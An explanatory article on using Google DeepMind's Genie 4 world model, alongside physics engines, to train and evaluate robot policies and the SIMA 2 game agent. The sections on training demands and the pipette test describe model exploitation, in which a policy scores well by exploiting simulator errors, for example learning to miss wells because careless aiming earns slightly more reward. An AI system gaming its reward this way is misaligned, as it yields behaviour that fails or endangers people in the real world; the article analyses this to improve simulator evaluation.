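# Genie 4 as a simulator for training and testing robots and AI agents

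## Generated worlds, physics engines and the two uses of a simulator

Genie 4 is an interactive world model made by Google DeepMind. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. From a written description or a picture, Genie 4 generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it, and the user can change the scene by typing. Google announced it in late October 2026 and at first gave access only to selected testers (Gangwar, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, 2026). Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, suggests using it for film-making, teaching and design, and for training and testing AI agents in realistic generated environments before they work in the physical world.

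That last use puts Genie 4 alongside physics engines, which roboticists have long used to train and test their machines. A physics engine stores the positions, masses and contacts of objects and updates them with equations. As of early December 2026, no published result covers a robot trained or tested in Genie 4 itself, so the available evidence comes from other learned simulators and from physics engines.

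### Why robots train in simulation

A robot's *policy* is the rule, today usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into its next action. One run of a policy from a starting state is a *rollout*. A policy that learns by trial and error may need an enormous number of rollouts, and on a real machine each one takes up the robot's time and often that of a person, who puts the objects back afterwards. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists hardware cost, dependence on people and the difficulty of automation as the bottlenecks. A half-trained policy could also swing an arm into the table or into somebody standing nearby.

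A simulated crash does no damage. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips, faster than real time, and can start every attempt from exactly the same state. Aljalbout and colleagues credit simulated training for four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drone controllers that beat human racing champions.

Testing is expensive too, and the expense grows as policies become more general, because a robot that can do many tasks needs trials on all of them. One remedy is to automate the real trials. *AutoEval* (2025) does this with a small robot arm, though it still treats trials run by people as the gold standard.

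Recorded video cannot replace a simulator here because it does not respond to the robot's actions. A robot works in a *closed loop*, in which each action depends on the latest observation, and that observation depends on earlier actions. If a gripper lands a centimetre further left than it did in the recording, the next camera image should differ too, but the recording does not contain that image.

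### A cup on a table, in a physics engine

Suppose a robot finger pushes a cup across a table. The *Overview* for MuJoCo, a free physics engine that Google DeepMind owns, describes two sets of data used in a simulation. One is a fixed description of the scene, including the shapes, masses and friction of the cup, finger and table. The other holds everything that changes, such as positions, velocities and forces.

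At each step the engine works out where every object is and which objects touch, adds up the forces, solves for the accelerations, and uses them to move the scene forward by a short interval. MuJoCo's *Computation* gives the central equation as

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

v̇ is the acceleration of all the joints and free objects, M is their inertia, c is the effect of gravity and rotation, and τ is the applied forces, including those of the motors. The last term, Jᵀf, represents the forces where things touch, which are the hard part to compute. For a cup already sliding in a straight line, the equation reduces to v̇ = F/m − μg, where F is the push, m is the cup's mass, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 0.3 kg cup with a friction coefficient of 0.2, under a push of one newton, speeds up by about 1.4 metres per second every second. With steps of two milliseconds,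 the engine adds a small amount to the cup's speed, moves the cup by a fraction of a millimetre, and repeats this 500 times for each simulated second.

The arithmetic is reliable, so the errors come mostly from the inputs people supply. Aljalbout and colleagues use the pushing task to show how hard these inputs are to determine. If a block resists a push, the cause may be its mass, its friction or both. Similarly, a 0.4 kg cup with a friction coefficient of 0.115 responds to the one-newton push exactly as the 0.3 kg cup does, so an engineer who watched only that push could enter either pair of values. Under a two-newton push, however, the 0.3 kg cup would accelerate at about 4.7 metres per second squared and the 0.4 kg cup at about 3.9. A policy trained on the wrong cup would therefore push the real one too far or not far enough.

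Other errors come from shortcuts that keep the simulation fast. Engines usually treat bodies as perfectly rigid, assume that motors respond instantly, and use simplified models of the contact between surfaces. MuJoCo's documentation describes both its own contact model and the common alternative as approximations to physical reality. MuJoCo also simplifies shapes. It detects collisions for a scanned object by using its convex hull, the shape that tight wrapping would give it. A cup loaded as a single scan therefore looks hollow on the screen but behaves as though it had a lid, so a sugar cube dropped into it would rest on top. A modeller can avoid this by building the cup from several pieces. The engine also leaves out anything that nobody has modelled, so a tipped cup spills no coffee unless the coffee was modelled too.

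### The same cup in a world model

A world model such as Genie stores the weights of a neural network, fixed after training, and a compressed record of recent frames. It has no separate entry for an object such as a cup. At each step, the network uses the record and the latest action to produce the next frame, which is then added to the record. In the heise online interview *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Jack Parker-Holder, who leads the Genie research, compared this procedure to a language model's. A conventional video generator makes the whole clip at once.

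The network therefore has no explicit values for mass or friction that anyone could look up or correct. How far the cup slides depends on how similar-looking objects moved in the training video. A steel cup and a plastic cup with the same paint look alike in the first frame, so the network has to guess the material or infer it from how the cup moves once the finger touches it.

The approach is attractive because nobody has to write the equations. In *Genie*, the paper on the first model in the series, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained one version on videos of robot arms and found that it had learned how a bag of crisps deforms when a gripper handles it, which is laborious to model by hand. Aljalbout and colleagues accept that a simulator learned from real footage could be closer to reality than a hand-built one, but they note that its errors compound over long predictions, it performs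 poorly in unfamiliar settings, and it needs a lot of data.

Errors compound in physics engines as well as in generated worlds. In an engine, small inaccuracies in the integration add up over a long simulated task, so the cup ends up slightly out of place but keeps its size and weight. A world model generates each frame from earlier generated frames, so the cup can also change shape or colour, or disappear. The risk is greatest when the robot's arm briefly hides the cup. *Object permanence* means that an object keeps its identity, place and state while out of view. An engine provides this automatically because it stores the cup's coordinates whether or not a camera sees the cup, while a world model has to reconstruct the cup from earlier frames.

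Scoring a policy also works differently. In MuJoCo, a program can read the cup's position directly and reward the policy for each centimetre the cup moves towards its target. A generated world produces pictures, so a person or another model must judge from them whether the cup reached the target.

### Steering by action and steering by text

A robot can practise in a world model only if the next frame depends on what the robot just did, which is called *action conditioning*. The action may be a key press that moves a game character or a command that turns a robot arm's elbow joint by two degrees. *Text steering* means changing a generated world with written instructions while it is running, such as "the cup slides to the left".

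Action conditioning and text steering can both produce the same picture of a sliding cup. With action conditioning, the cup moves only if the joint commands bring the finger to it, and a clumsy command should knock it over. With text steering, the cup slides because a sentence describes it sliding, so the result doesn't show whether any motor command would have caused the slide. Text steering can therefore test whether a plan looks sensible or present an agent with an unexpected event, but it gives a policy no practice in controlling an arm. DeepMind's robotics example for Genie 4 uses text steering, feeding written steps to the running world.

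### Genie 1 to Genie 3

Action conditioning normally requires video with a record of which button or motor command accompanied each frame. Such data is scarce because internet video doesn't include that record. For the first Genie, published in February 2024, Bruce and colleagues had their system infer the actions. During training, one network received a stretch of video plus the next frame and summarised the change between them as one of eight codes. A second network received the earlier frames and the code and predicted the next frame. With so few codes, each came to stand for a common kind of change, such as a move to the right or a jump. After training, the player, rather than the first network, chose the code and learned what each one did by trying it.

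Genie 1's main model learned from 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. In the separate robot-video model, the learned codes, called *latent actions*, corresponded to arm movements such as down, up and left. They differ greatly from motor commands, which specify angles or forces at every joint, and an agent that learns with them needs some labelled examples to translate them into real controls. Genie 1 also ran at about one frame per second and used only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video.

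Genie 2 followed in December 2024. It turned a single image into a three-dimensional world that responded to keyboard and mouse. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) showed several videos that began from the same frame and diverged as the player chose different actions, which is what learning by trial and error requires. The worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. The samples came from a version too slow for live play, and a faster version produced poorer images.

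Genie 3, announced in August 2025, ran live at 24 frames per second and 720p, up from 360p according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reported that the model's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. The model also introduced "promptable world events", which let users steer the world with text. *Genie 3* noted that the agent did not necessarily carry out these events itself, and that it could still perform only a narrow range of actions directly. Genie 4 keeps the live, frame-by-frame design and adds sound and closer ties to Google's Gemini models.

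### What training demands

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on the real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues call it the performance gap and write it as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected total reward of policy π, with later rewards counting for less. They distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the mismatch between the simulated and real environments. A simulator may get the wallpaper or even the friction wrong without harming a policy that depends on neither.

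A policy in training tends to find the simulator errors that matter, because it tries all sorts of actions, most of them bad at first, and keeps whatever earns reward. The simulator therefore has to predict the results of bad actions correctly. For example, a world model might be trained on videos in which people nearly always move cups carefully, with few examples of cups flying off tables. When a policy shoves a cup violently, the model might show it coming to rest at the table's edge, and the policy would learn that violent shoves work. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score very well in simulation by taking advantage of such inaccuracies, a failure known as model exploitation, and that the resulting behaviour can endanger the robot and the people around it.

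However, a simulator does not need to be perfectly accurate everywhere. The survey cites work in which a model that was most accurate around high-reward behaviour produced better controllers than one that was equally accurate throughout. There is a limit to how much accuracy can be given up. In the case of the violent shove, the simulator can be imprecise about how the cup breaks, but it must show that the cup falls.

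The older answer to the sim-to-real gap is *domain randomization*. For every rollout, the engineer draws new values for the cup's mass and friction, say a mass between 0.2 and 0.5 kg, instead of trying to find the true ones. Lighting, textures, sensor noise and delays are randomized too. A policy that succeeds across the whole range has a fair chance of working on the real cup, provided the real cup falls within that range. An early application, in 2017, was drone navigation. Later work used the method for walking robots, drone racing and a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. For the hand, the training program widened the ranges automatically as the policy improved.

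Randomization can vary only what the simulator represents, so varying masses won't prepare a policy for handling coffee if the engine doesn't simulate the liquid. It is also harder to apply to generated worlds. Prompts can vary the kitchen, the light and the pattern on the cup almost endlessly, but there is no friction value to randomize. A user can ask for an icy table, but the model may not make the cup slide as it would on ice.

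### What evaluation demands

A simulator used for evaluation can be less accurate than one used for training. A developer with several candidate policies and little time on the real robot mainly wants to know which policy is best. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMPLER, a set of test environments designed so that a policy that beats another in reality should also beat it in the simulator, even if the exact scores differ.

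Their measure of failure, the mean maximum rank violation, is based on the pairs of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order. Each policy is assigned the largest difference in real success rate among the misordered pairs it belongs to, and these values are averaged over all the policies. Suppose policies A, B and C succeed in 80, 60 and 55 per cent of real trials. If a simulator gives them 50, 30 and 35 per cent, every score is at least 20 points too low and B and C are swapped, but the violation is only 0.03 because B and C have nearly equal real success rates. If a simulator gives them 70, 75 and 55 per cent, every score is closer, but the violation is 0.13 because B is ranked above A, which really succeeds 20 points more often.

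Over roughly 1,500 rollouts, Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between results in SIMPLER and on real robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) later reported less favorable results. It tested five policies that take camera images and written instructions on nine tabletop tasks, using real arms and three sets of simulated tests built on physics engines. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as in reality and 0 means no relation, SIMPLER averaged 0.40, VLA-Arena 0.575 and REALM 0.70. Scores for VLA-Arena, which runs on MuJoCo, ranged from 1 when the wording of instructions changed to 0 when lighting or image quality changed. Briefly training the policies further on data from REALM raised REALM's score to 0.875.

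These numbers are rough because they compare only five policies, and each real success rate comes from about 45 trials. Swapping two adjacent policies in the ranking lowers a perfect score to 0.9, and each success rate is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. The gap between 0.575 and 0.70 could easily be chance. The low scores are still evidence against assuming that a working physics engine automatically ranks policies reliably.

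The comparison also tested whether policies failed for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. On the real arms, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced that order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes hurt most, which could lead a developer to fix the wrong weakness.

Even to rank policies correctly, a simulator must be conditioned on their actions. Two policies may follow the same plan for handling the cup, one with a steady hand and the other with a tremor. If the simulator were controlled only by captions, both policies would send the same captions and get the same score.

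## Genie 4 and the simulated Apollo robot playing checkers

DeepMind has shown one experiment that connects Genie 4 to a planner for robots. A simulated humanoid called Apollo plays checkers in a generated scene while a second AI model writes captions as instructions for what happens next. DeepMind presented the experiment when it launched Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Raia Hadsell, Diego Rivas and Hang Qi announced the launch in the company's post *Genie 4: A new generation of world simulation*. Their summary lists native audio, "advanced physics", natural human motion and steering by Google's Gemini models.

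Much of DeepMind's case for using Genie 4 with robots and agents concerns the future. So far it has shown the Apollo experiment and a clip of an industrial arm with a pipette. Its product page describes the robotics work as exploring "early applications" and lists, under future uses, that SIMA, its agent for virtual worlds, could learn new skills in Genie 4. DeepMind also makes the much bolder claim that sending a robot's plan to Genie 4 as captions "unlocks an infinite playground for robotics simulations", but it gives no success rate. Rivas was more cautious at the press briefing, where he said that Genie 4 was at an early stage and that the form of a finished product was still unclear, according to 喻 (2026), in *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局*, a report for the Chinese outlet The Paper.

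### How the models divide the work

Genie 4 itself generates the pictures and the sound. 雷峰网's *拉爆游戏引擎？*, an analysis from a Chinese technology news site, treats the generation of each new frame as a conditional probability. In symbols, the model draws the next frame from

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

where the x's are frames, a is the user's latest key press or mouse movement and c is the text in force at that moment. If a user types "it begins to snow", c changes, snowy frames become more probable, and the scene carries on without a restart. A key press changes a. Both inputs feed the same prediction, and the formula doesn't determine which one wins when they conflict.

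Two Gemini models support Genie 4. Google DeepMind says Gemini Omni, which generates video, anchors the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour, but has not explained whether Omni does this by supplying training examples, network weights or something else. Gemini 3.8 Flash works while the scene is running. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) describes it as a guiding agent that watches the incoming frames, plans steps and checks whether they have happened.

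One of DeepMind's sample scenes has a magician beside an open box with a peacock in it. Suppose a user types "make the peacock vanish". Flash might split the request into three events: the magician covers the box with a cloth, pulls the cloth away, and shows that the box is empty. After the first event, it would check the frames to see whether the cloth covers the box, then send the second instruction or repeat the first.

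Flash and Genie 4 run at different speeds. Genie 4 produces a frame about every 42 milliseconds and cannot pause while Flash processes the last few frames. 雷峰网 gives the example of a virtual motorcycle approaching a red light. The motorcycle keeps moving while Flash detects the light and writes an instruction to brake. At 50 kilometres an hour, it covers about 14 metres each second, so the instruction could arrive after the motorcycle has crossed the line. 雷峰网 suggests stamping each instruction with the time of the observation it is based on and discarding any that are too old. DeepMind has not published how it schedules the two models.

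### Apollo at the board

The real Apollo is a humanoid robot built by Apptronik, an American company. For the checkers experiment, DeepMind paired Genie 4 with Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model that Google also promotes for robotics. A user sets a task, and Argon breaks it into detailed steps, which it sends to Genie 4 as text captions. Genie 4 receives the captions while it is generating the scene and draws Apollo carrying out the steps.

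The captions are *interleaved*, meaning they arrive between stretches of generated frames, so nobody has to decide the whole sequence of events beforehand. Argon could change the plan after seeing an unexpected move.

Even a single checkers move is demanding to simulate. Suppose one caption has Apollo's fingers close on a red disc and the next has the hand carry the disc to another square. Under the second caption, Genie 4 has to move the arm and that disc while keeping the other discs still, all 23 of them at the start of a game. As 雷峰网 points out, the arm also has to keep the grip it established under the earlier caption.

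A real robot can lift a checkers disc off the board only if its fingers land in the right place and squeeze hard enough for friction to hold the disc. DeepMind describes no part of the experiment that specifies finger position or grip force. Argon sends sentences, and Genie 4 turns them into pictures of a robot succeeding or failing. In DeepMind's earlier tests of SIMA in Genie 3, SIMA sent its own control inputs and Genie 3 received no information about the task. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google as saying that "Genie 3 is not aware of the agent's goal". Argon's captions, by contrast, pass at least part of the goal to Genie 4.

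One advantage of checkers as a demonstration is that a simple program can referee it. The usual board has 32 playable squares, so the program can store the whole position in a short list and reject an illegal jump or a disc that appears from nowhere. 雷峰网 recommends an independent rule checker of this kind. The program would still have to read the board from generated pictures, and it would accept a legal move in which the disc floated to its new square without Apollo touching it. It therefore can't check how Apollo handles the discs, which is the part a roboticist would want to practise.

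### Why DeepMind combines a language model with a world model

At the press briefing, Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, predicted that "hybrid world models" would become more common. According to 喻, he said Gemini would generate code and text, and Genie would receive them in real time and simulate the world at different levels of abstraction. On its product page, DeepMind similarly credits the Gemini models with the reasoning that helps keep a simulation coherent.

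The division of labour makes sense because a network trained to predict video can generate a hand moving a disc, but its training data may include too few checkers games for it to learn which moves are legal. A language model can apply the rules and keep a plan in words long after the frames that prompted it have dropped out of the world model's memory. It can also add problems to a simulation. For a robot that clears tables, Gemini could write a scene in which a glass tips over halfway through the job, and a planner watching the scene would have to decide what to do about the spill.

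Kulkarni's mention of code may matter more than his mention of text, because code can store exact facts. If a short program held the position of every disc and Genie 4 only drew the board, a disc hidden behind Apollo's arm would keep its square, just as it would in a physics engine. 雷峰网 calls this approach structured state. The system explicitly records each object's identity, place and history and feeds the record to the video model. The difficulty is keeping the record and the picture in agreement. The record may list a door as closed while the next frame shows it open, and the system then needs a way to decide which is correct. According to DeepMind, the Apollo experiment used text captions.

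In *Google Genie 4 brings world models closer to robot and AI testing*, Yasar (2026) judged that Genie 4 could help companies test robots and agents in virtual environments, but that simulation accuracy remained a hurdle. The hybrid design improves planning and perhaps continuity, but it does little to make simulated contact more accurate, because neither Gemini's captions nor Genie's frames contain a calculation of force.

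### Scrabble tiles and the empty space

DeepMind has not published Argon's captions for the checkers game, but Google has published the instructions for a similar experiment. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), published two weeks before the Genie 4 launch, describes "Omni control", in which Argon steered Gemini Omni instead of Genie 4. A pair of hands had to line up five Scrabble tiles scattered on a table to spell ARGON.

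Argon wrote a timestamped description of a small movement, such as fingertips pushing a tile, and Omni generated the video. Argon then inspected selected frames and wrote the next description. It never sent a command to a hand. The published run took 33 steps.

In its prompt, Google instructs Argon to limit these descriptions to one simple movement in one direction at a time, and to keep the idle hand out of the way so it doesn't block the camera's view of the tiles. Argon should also "Explicitly state which areas of the workspace become empty after an object moves."

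A physics engine would not need this instruction, but a video model may leave a copy of the tile behind or fill the gap with something else. This is probably why Google has Argon state that the space is empty, although Rao does not give the reason. The instruction about idle hands probably also helps the video model keep the table consistent, since a tile hidden behind a hand may reappear with a different letter.

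These tricks improve the video but make it weaker evidence about a robot. If Argon writes that a fingertip pushes the A five centimetres to the left, Omni can draw exactly that, and Argon will find the tile in the right place and move on to the next letter. Like the sliding cup, the tile moves that way because a sentence describes it, whereas a real fingertip might have spun the tile round or slipped off.

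Argon's inspection is still useful for catching videos that don't follow their instructions. If Omni leaves a duplicate A on the table, Argon can spot it and revise the prompt. But because the inspection compares the picture with the caption, it misses instructions that no real hand could follow. In the same post, Rao also describes Argon directing a real arm, whose software returns the status "grasp_failed" when the fingers close on nothing, whatever Argon had planned. Argon then has to look again and retry.

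Omni control is indirect evidence about Genie 4, because the two models are different and DeepMind may have solved the problem of leftover objects in the newer one. But the set-up is much the same, since in both experiments Argon writes what should happen and a video model draws it.

### One pipette in two positions

DeepMind's pipette clip raises the same difficulty with a standard industrial robot, the UR5, a six-jointed arm made by Universal Robots. In the prompt, the robot "holds a pipette and dispenses liquid into a lab plate, triggering tiny electric sparks". Dispensing liquid into a lab plate doesn't normally produce sparks. They appear because the prompt included them, and the liquid may reach the plate for the same reason. DeepMind files the clip under directing complex events, where it promises "plausible cause-and-effect sequences", and the product should produce sparks when a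 film-maker requests them.

A robot learning to pipette illustrates the problem. A common type of lab plate has 96 small wells whose centres are nine millimetres apart. On a real bench, if the arm holds the tip directly over the centre of a well, the liquid fills that well. If the tip is 4.5 millimetres to one side, it is above the wall between two wells, and the liquid wets the wall and perhaps both wells.

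Suppose that a well-aimed and a badly aimed attempt both reach a generated world with the caption "the robot dispenses the liquid into the well". The model may draw a filled well both times, because the caption describes a success and pipettes in the training video nearly always hit their wells. A second model that checks the frames then marks both attempts as complete, since the frames show the arm descending, the liquid leaving the tip and the arm rising. 雷峰网 calls this a self-confirming loop and compares it to a contest in which AI is both the athlete and the referee. Its analysis uses the pipette example to argue that an agent cannot learn that position errors cause failure if good and bad aim produce the same successful picture.

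Invented figures can illustrate the effect on training. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 for a filled well, and the generated world shows a filled well in 97 per cent of aligned attempts and 96 per cent of misaligned ones. Careful aiming then earns only 0.01 more on average, which gives the policy very little to learn from. If it also takes a second longer, and the developer subtracts 0.02 for each extra second to encourage speed, careful aiming earns 0.95 and careless aiming 0.96, so the policy would learn to miss. This is model exploitation, and the exploited error came from the caption.

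A checking model might do better if it required more evidence. 雷峰网 suggests that it label each step as under way, complete, failed or unconfirmed, and look again when the picture is ambiguous. A raised arm, for example, does not prove that any liquid left the tip. But looking again only helps if the scene contains more evidence. A technician can check a real transfer by weighing the plate before and after, but a generated plate has no weight, and a closer view of it is another generated picture.

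As a remedy, the analysis proposes a counterfactual test, in which a tester keeps the starting scene the same, changes one thing the robot does, and checks whether the outcome changes as physics requires. Genie 4 accepts no commands for the arm's joints, so the tester would have to set the tip's position in the starting image. The test would use two images that are identical except that the tip is 4.5 millimetres further to one side in the second. It would also be worth comparing a neutral caption, such as "the arm presses the plunger and rises", with one that states that the liquid fills the well.

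That makes four combinations, and each would need many runs because a generative model can continue the same start in different ways. The people who score the clips should not see the captions. The table gives invented results for two kinds of simulator. Each result is the share of runs in which the well ends up full.

| Tip's starting position | Position decides, neutral caption | Position decides, caption states success | Text decides, neutral caption | Text decides, caption states success |
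|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the well | 95% | 95% | 70% | 98% |
| Over the wall | 5% | 5% | 60% | 97% |

In the simulator where the tip's position determines the outcome, moving the tip lowers the success rate by 90 points, and the caption's wording makes no difference. In the simulator where the text determines the outcome, moving the tip lowers the success rate by ten points with the neutral caption and by one point with the more optimistic one. Switching from the neutral caption to the more optimistic one raises the rate by up to 37 points. With 50 runs for each combination, chance could easily explain the ten-point drop but not the 90-point drop.

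A good result would be encouraging, but it would show only that Genie 4's output depends on where the pipette is in the picture. Testing whether a given set of motor commands would have brought the pipette there requires a model that accepts motor commands. As of early December 2026, nobody has published a counterfactual test of this kind for Genie 4, so it is unknown how strongly its captions override the scene.

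### Extra castles and a new helmet

The picture can also fail to match the caption. Popular AI collected several cases that users of the forum Hacker News had noticed in DeepMind's launch footage. In a scene with a dragon, a second castle appears as the camera moves. A castle tower changes from square to round over about eleven seconds. One of two people riding a motorcycle in Hong Kong is bareheaded at first and later wears a helmet.

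DeepMind's published prompts help in judging these reports. The dragon prompt specifies one huge castle. The motorcycle prompt describes a driver without a helmet and a passenger with one, so Genie 4 may have transferred the helmet from one person to the other. A viewer's observation of a promotional video is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, and Popular AI says that these reports are not a controlled audit. But the reports are easy to check. DeepMind chose the clips and says it shortened them, which may have removed some failures.

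DeepMind acknowledges in its list of limitations that visual details and object permanence can drift. The drift becomes more noticeable as a simulation runs longer, after several complex edits by prompt, and when the user moves around the scene. The first two conditions closely fit the checkers experiment, because a game takes time and a plan delivered as a series of captions is a series of edits. A film-maker could tolerate a tower that changes shape, but a disc that changes colour or slips to the next square would spoil the game.

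Several other entries on the list matter for robots:

- Genie 4 often produces legible writing only when the words are in the opening description. A robot that has to read the labels on sample tubes could not rely on them.
- It cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, so a company should not expect an exact copy of its own warehouse.
- Complex interactions between several independent agents remain an open research problem, which affects any test of robots that work beside people or other robots.

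Drift makes the pipette problem harder to diagnose. If a well is empty at the end of a run, the tip may have missed, or the liquid may have vanished from the picture. Popular AI proposes repeated tests that would help separate these causes, such as putting an object behind a wall, walking away, and coming back to check that the same object is still in the same place. The count should cover every run, including the bad ones that a launch video would leave out. If testers knew how often a well empties when nobody touches it, they could subtract that rate from the failure rate attributed to the robot.

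### One minute, two minutes or several

喻 writes that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for about two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. That would put Genie 3 at about one minute, which seems to contradict Parker-Holder and Fruchter's August 2025 announcement that Genie 3 stayed consistent for a few minutes.

The one-minute figure was probably a limit on users' sessions, since Genie 3 could run for several minutes in the laboratory. gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) describes the doubling as a change in the maximum length of an experience, from one minute to roughly two. overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) reports that Genie 3 sessions on Project Genie, Google's public web prototype for subscribers, lasted 60 seconds until November 2026. Google then raised the Genie 3 limit to three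 minutes, which is longer than Genie 4's limit of roughly two.

Genie 4 sessions have a hard limit of 120 seconds, according to a summary of Google DeepMind's developer documents by Phoenix Technology, a Chinese news outlet. The documents advise that the picture is most coherent, and objects most persistent, in the first 45 to 90 seconds. On its product page, DeepMind promises only "around a minute of continuous interaction", so a developer planning an experiment should count on about a minute. In the Apollo simulation, even the full two minutes would allow only 24 moves at five seconds each, which is too few for many complete games of checkers.

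### Access, controls and price

At the launch on 27 October, only selected testers could use Genie 4. On 18 November, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that it was coming to Project Genie for eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers, and members of the cheaper AI Pro plan could join a waiting list. A day later, Google let developers call it from their own programs (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). Kárník (2026), in *To musíte vyzkoušet*, reports that Genie 4 runs at 720p and 24 frames per second, the same as Genie 3.

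The controls suit a person exploring a scene. In DeepMind's recordings, users moved around and turned the camera with a keyboard and mouse, and typed text to change events. According to documents that Phoenix Technology summarised, the picture in the developer service responds to a key press after 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a fast connection and to a typed change after one or two seconds. Those delays are tolerable for exploring a scene but long for handling objects, because a cup knocked off a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. Control becomes noticeably jerky when the network round trip exceeds 150 milliseconds, and Google serves the model only from data centres in the United States.

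Genie 4 does not build a lasting three-dimensional scene, and a developer cannot reopen a session once it has ended. A physics engine can restart a simulation exactly, but the closest a developer can get with Genie 4 is to start a new session from the same picture and prompt.

Google DeepMind charges developers by the token, the unit of model input and output. Each frame uses 240 tokens, so a second of video uses 5,760. At $17.50 per million tokens, video costs about 10 cents a second, or $6.05 a minute. The 200 runs of the pipette test, at 20 seconds each, would cost about $400, which a university laboratory could afford. Closing the web page does not end a session at once, so failing to program an explicit stop request to the server can add to the bill.

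The public service is too limited and too expensive for trial-and-error training. On the highest of the three paid tiers, developers may run ten sessions at once and make 1,000 requests a day. If each request opens a full two-minute session, that provides about 33 hours of experience a day for about $12,000. A physics engine that runs 1,000 robots in parallel, even at real-time speed, produces the same amount in two minutes. DeepMind's own researchers do not face these prices or quotas, and their cost of running Genie 4 is not public.

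### What a robot developer would still need

The first thing Genie 4 lacks is an input for joint commands. It accepts text, pictures and ordinary navigation controls, while a policy for a UR5 must send a command to each of six joints many times a second. DeepMind could train a version that accepts such commands, but would need action-labelled video for each type of robot, or a common format for all of them.

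Genie 4 also returns no forces, only video with stereo sound. Many manipulation skills depend on touch. For example, the real arm in Rao's post has a command that lowers the gripper until it meets resistance, which a policy could not practise in Genie 4. A developer might try to estimate contact from the video, but a finger resting lightly on a plate can look the same as one about to crack it.

DeepMind also has not released a physics benchmark for Genie 4 that compares generated movements with measured ones. Popular AI remarks that a single convincing burst, like that of the watermelon in one launch scene, does not establish that mass and momentum behave consistently across hundreds of variations. For a simple benchmark, a tester could film a ball rolling off a ledge, give Genie 4 the first frame, and measure how far the generated ball lands from where the real one did, then repeat this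 with other heights and speeds.

The most important missing result is evidence that a policy's improvement in Genie 4 carries over to a real robot, or at least that a ranking of policies in Genie 4 matches real trials. The developer release in November did not provide this evidence, but it let outsiders start on the tests that need only pictures and text.

The keyboard controls suit agents without bodies better than they suit robots, because an agent that moves through a virtual world with key presses needs no joint commands or sense of touch. DeepMind has already had SIMA practise this way in worlds made by Genie 3.

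## SIMA 2: an agent practising in Genie 3 worlds

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in everyday language in three-dimensional video games. In late 2025, DeepMind let it practise in worlds made by Genie 3, had a second AI model score its attempts, and trained the agent on the results. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) presents this as the first working example of an agent learning inside a general world model, and calls it preliminary.

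SIMA stands for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first version in March 2024, after training it on a variety of commercial games. SIMA 1 learned over 600 skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, but it needed short, direct commands and could not reply. Its successor can also work out the steps towards a larger goal and discuss them with the user, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025).

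### From the screen to the keys

SIMA 2 receives what a human player would see, a stream of 720p colour frames, and has no access to the game's internal record of where things are. It also receives the current instruction and a limited history of frames, messages and its own notes. It writes its actions as text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into key presses (from 96 possible keys), mouse clicks and small mouse movements. When a user asks it to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, SIMA 2 writes a note to itself that this must be the red house down the street, then answers the user and walks there.

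The agent's network is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast language model that also accepts images. DeepMind trained it further on recordings of people playing. For some recordings, one person watched the screen and gave instructions while another played, so that each instruction caused the actions that followed it. DeepMind also used the larger Gemini Pro to add reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of clips, since people rarely write down their reasoning as they play. SIMA 2 then learned by trial and error on tasks that a program could check.

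This training made a large difference. Without it, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2 per cent of the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, and Gemini Pro 7.0 per cent. But the training also made SIMA 2 score 8 per cent lower than the original Flash-Lite on a coding test, 15 per cent lower on a mathematics test and nearly 20 per cent lower on a science test. The SIMA Team calls these losses minor, which seems too mild for an agent whose main advantage over SIMA 1 is its reasoning.

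### Scores in ordinary games

Most of the evidence about SIMA 2 comes from conventional software. Only the last two rows of this table involve generated worlds.

| Environment | In SIMA 2's original training? | Use in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial games and three research simulators | Yes | Training and scored tests |
| ASKA, a Viking survival game | No | Scored tests, then self-improvement |
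| Minecraft | No | Scored tests |
| The Gunk, an adventure game | No | Demonstration with a person giving instructions |
| Genie 3 urban worlds | No | Demonstrations, then self-improvement |
| Genie 3 natural worlds | No | Demonstrations, then tests of the improved agent |

In the ten training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced players. The research simulators could detect directly whether the agent had completed a task, such as lifting a cube. In the commercial games, either a program checked for success by reading messages on the screen, or five people independently judged a video of the attempt.

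DeepMind had made the tests harder since SIMA 1, and some now fail an agent that keeps acting after it has finished. SIMA 2's training included examples of standing still at that point, which may account for part of the doubling. Time limits, as short as three seconds for some tasks, also lowered the human scores.

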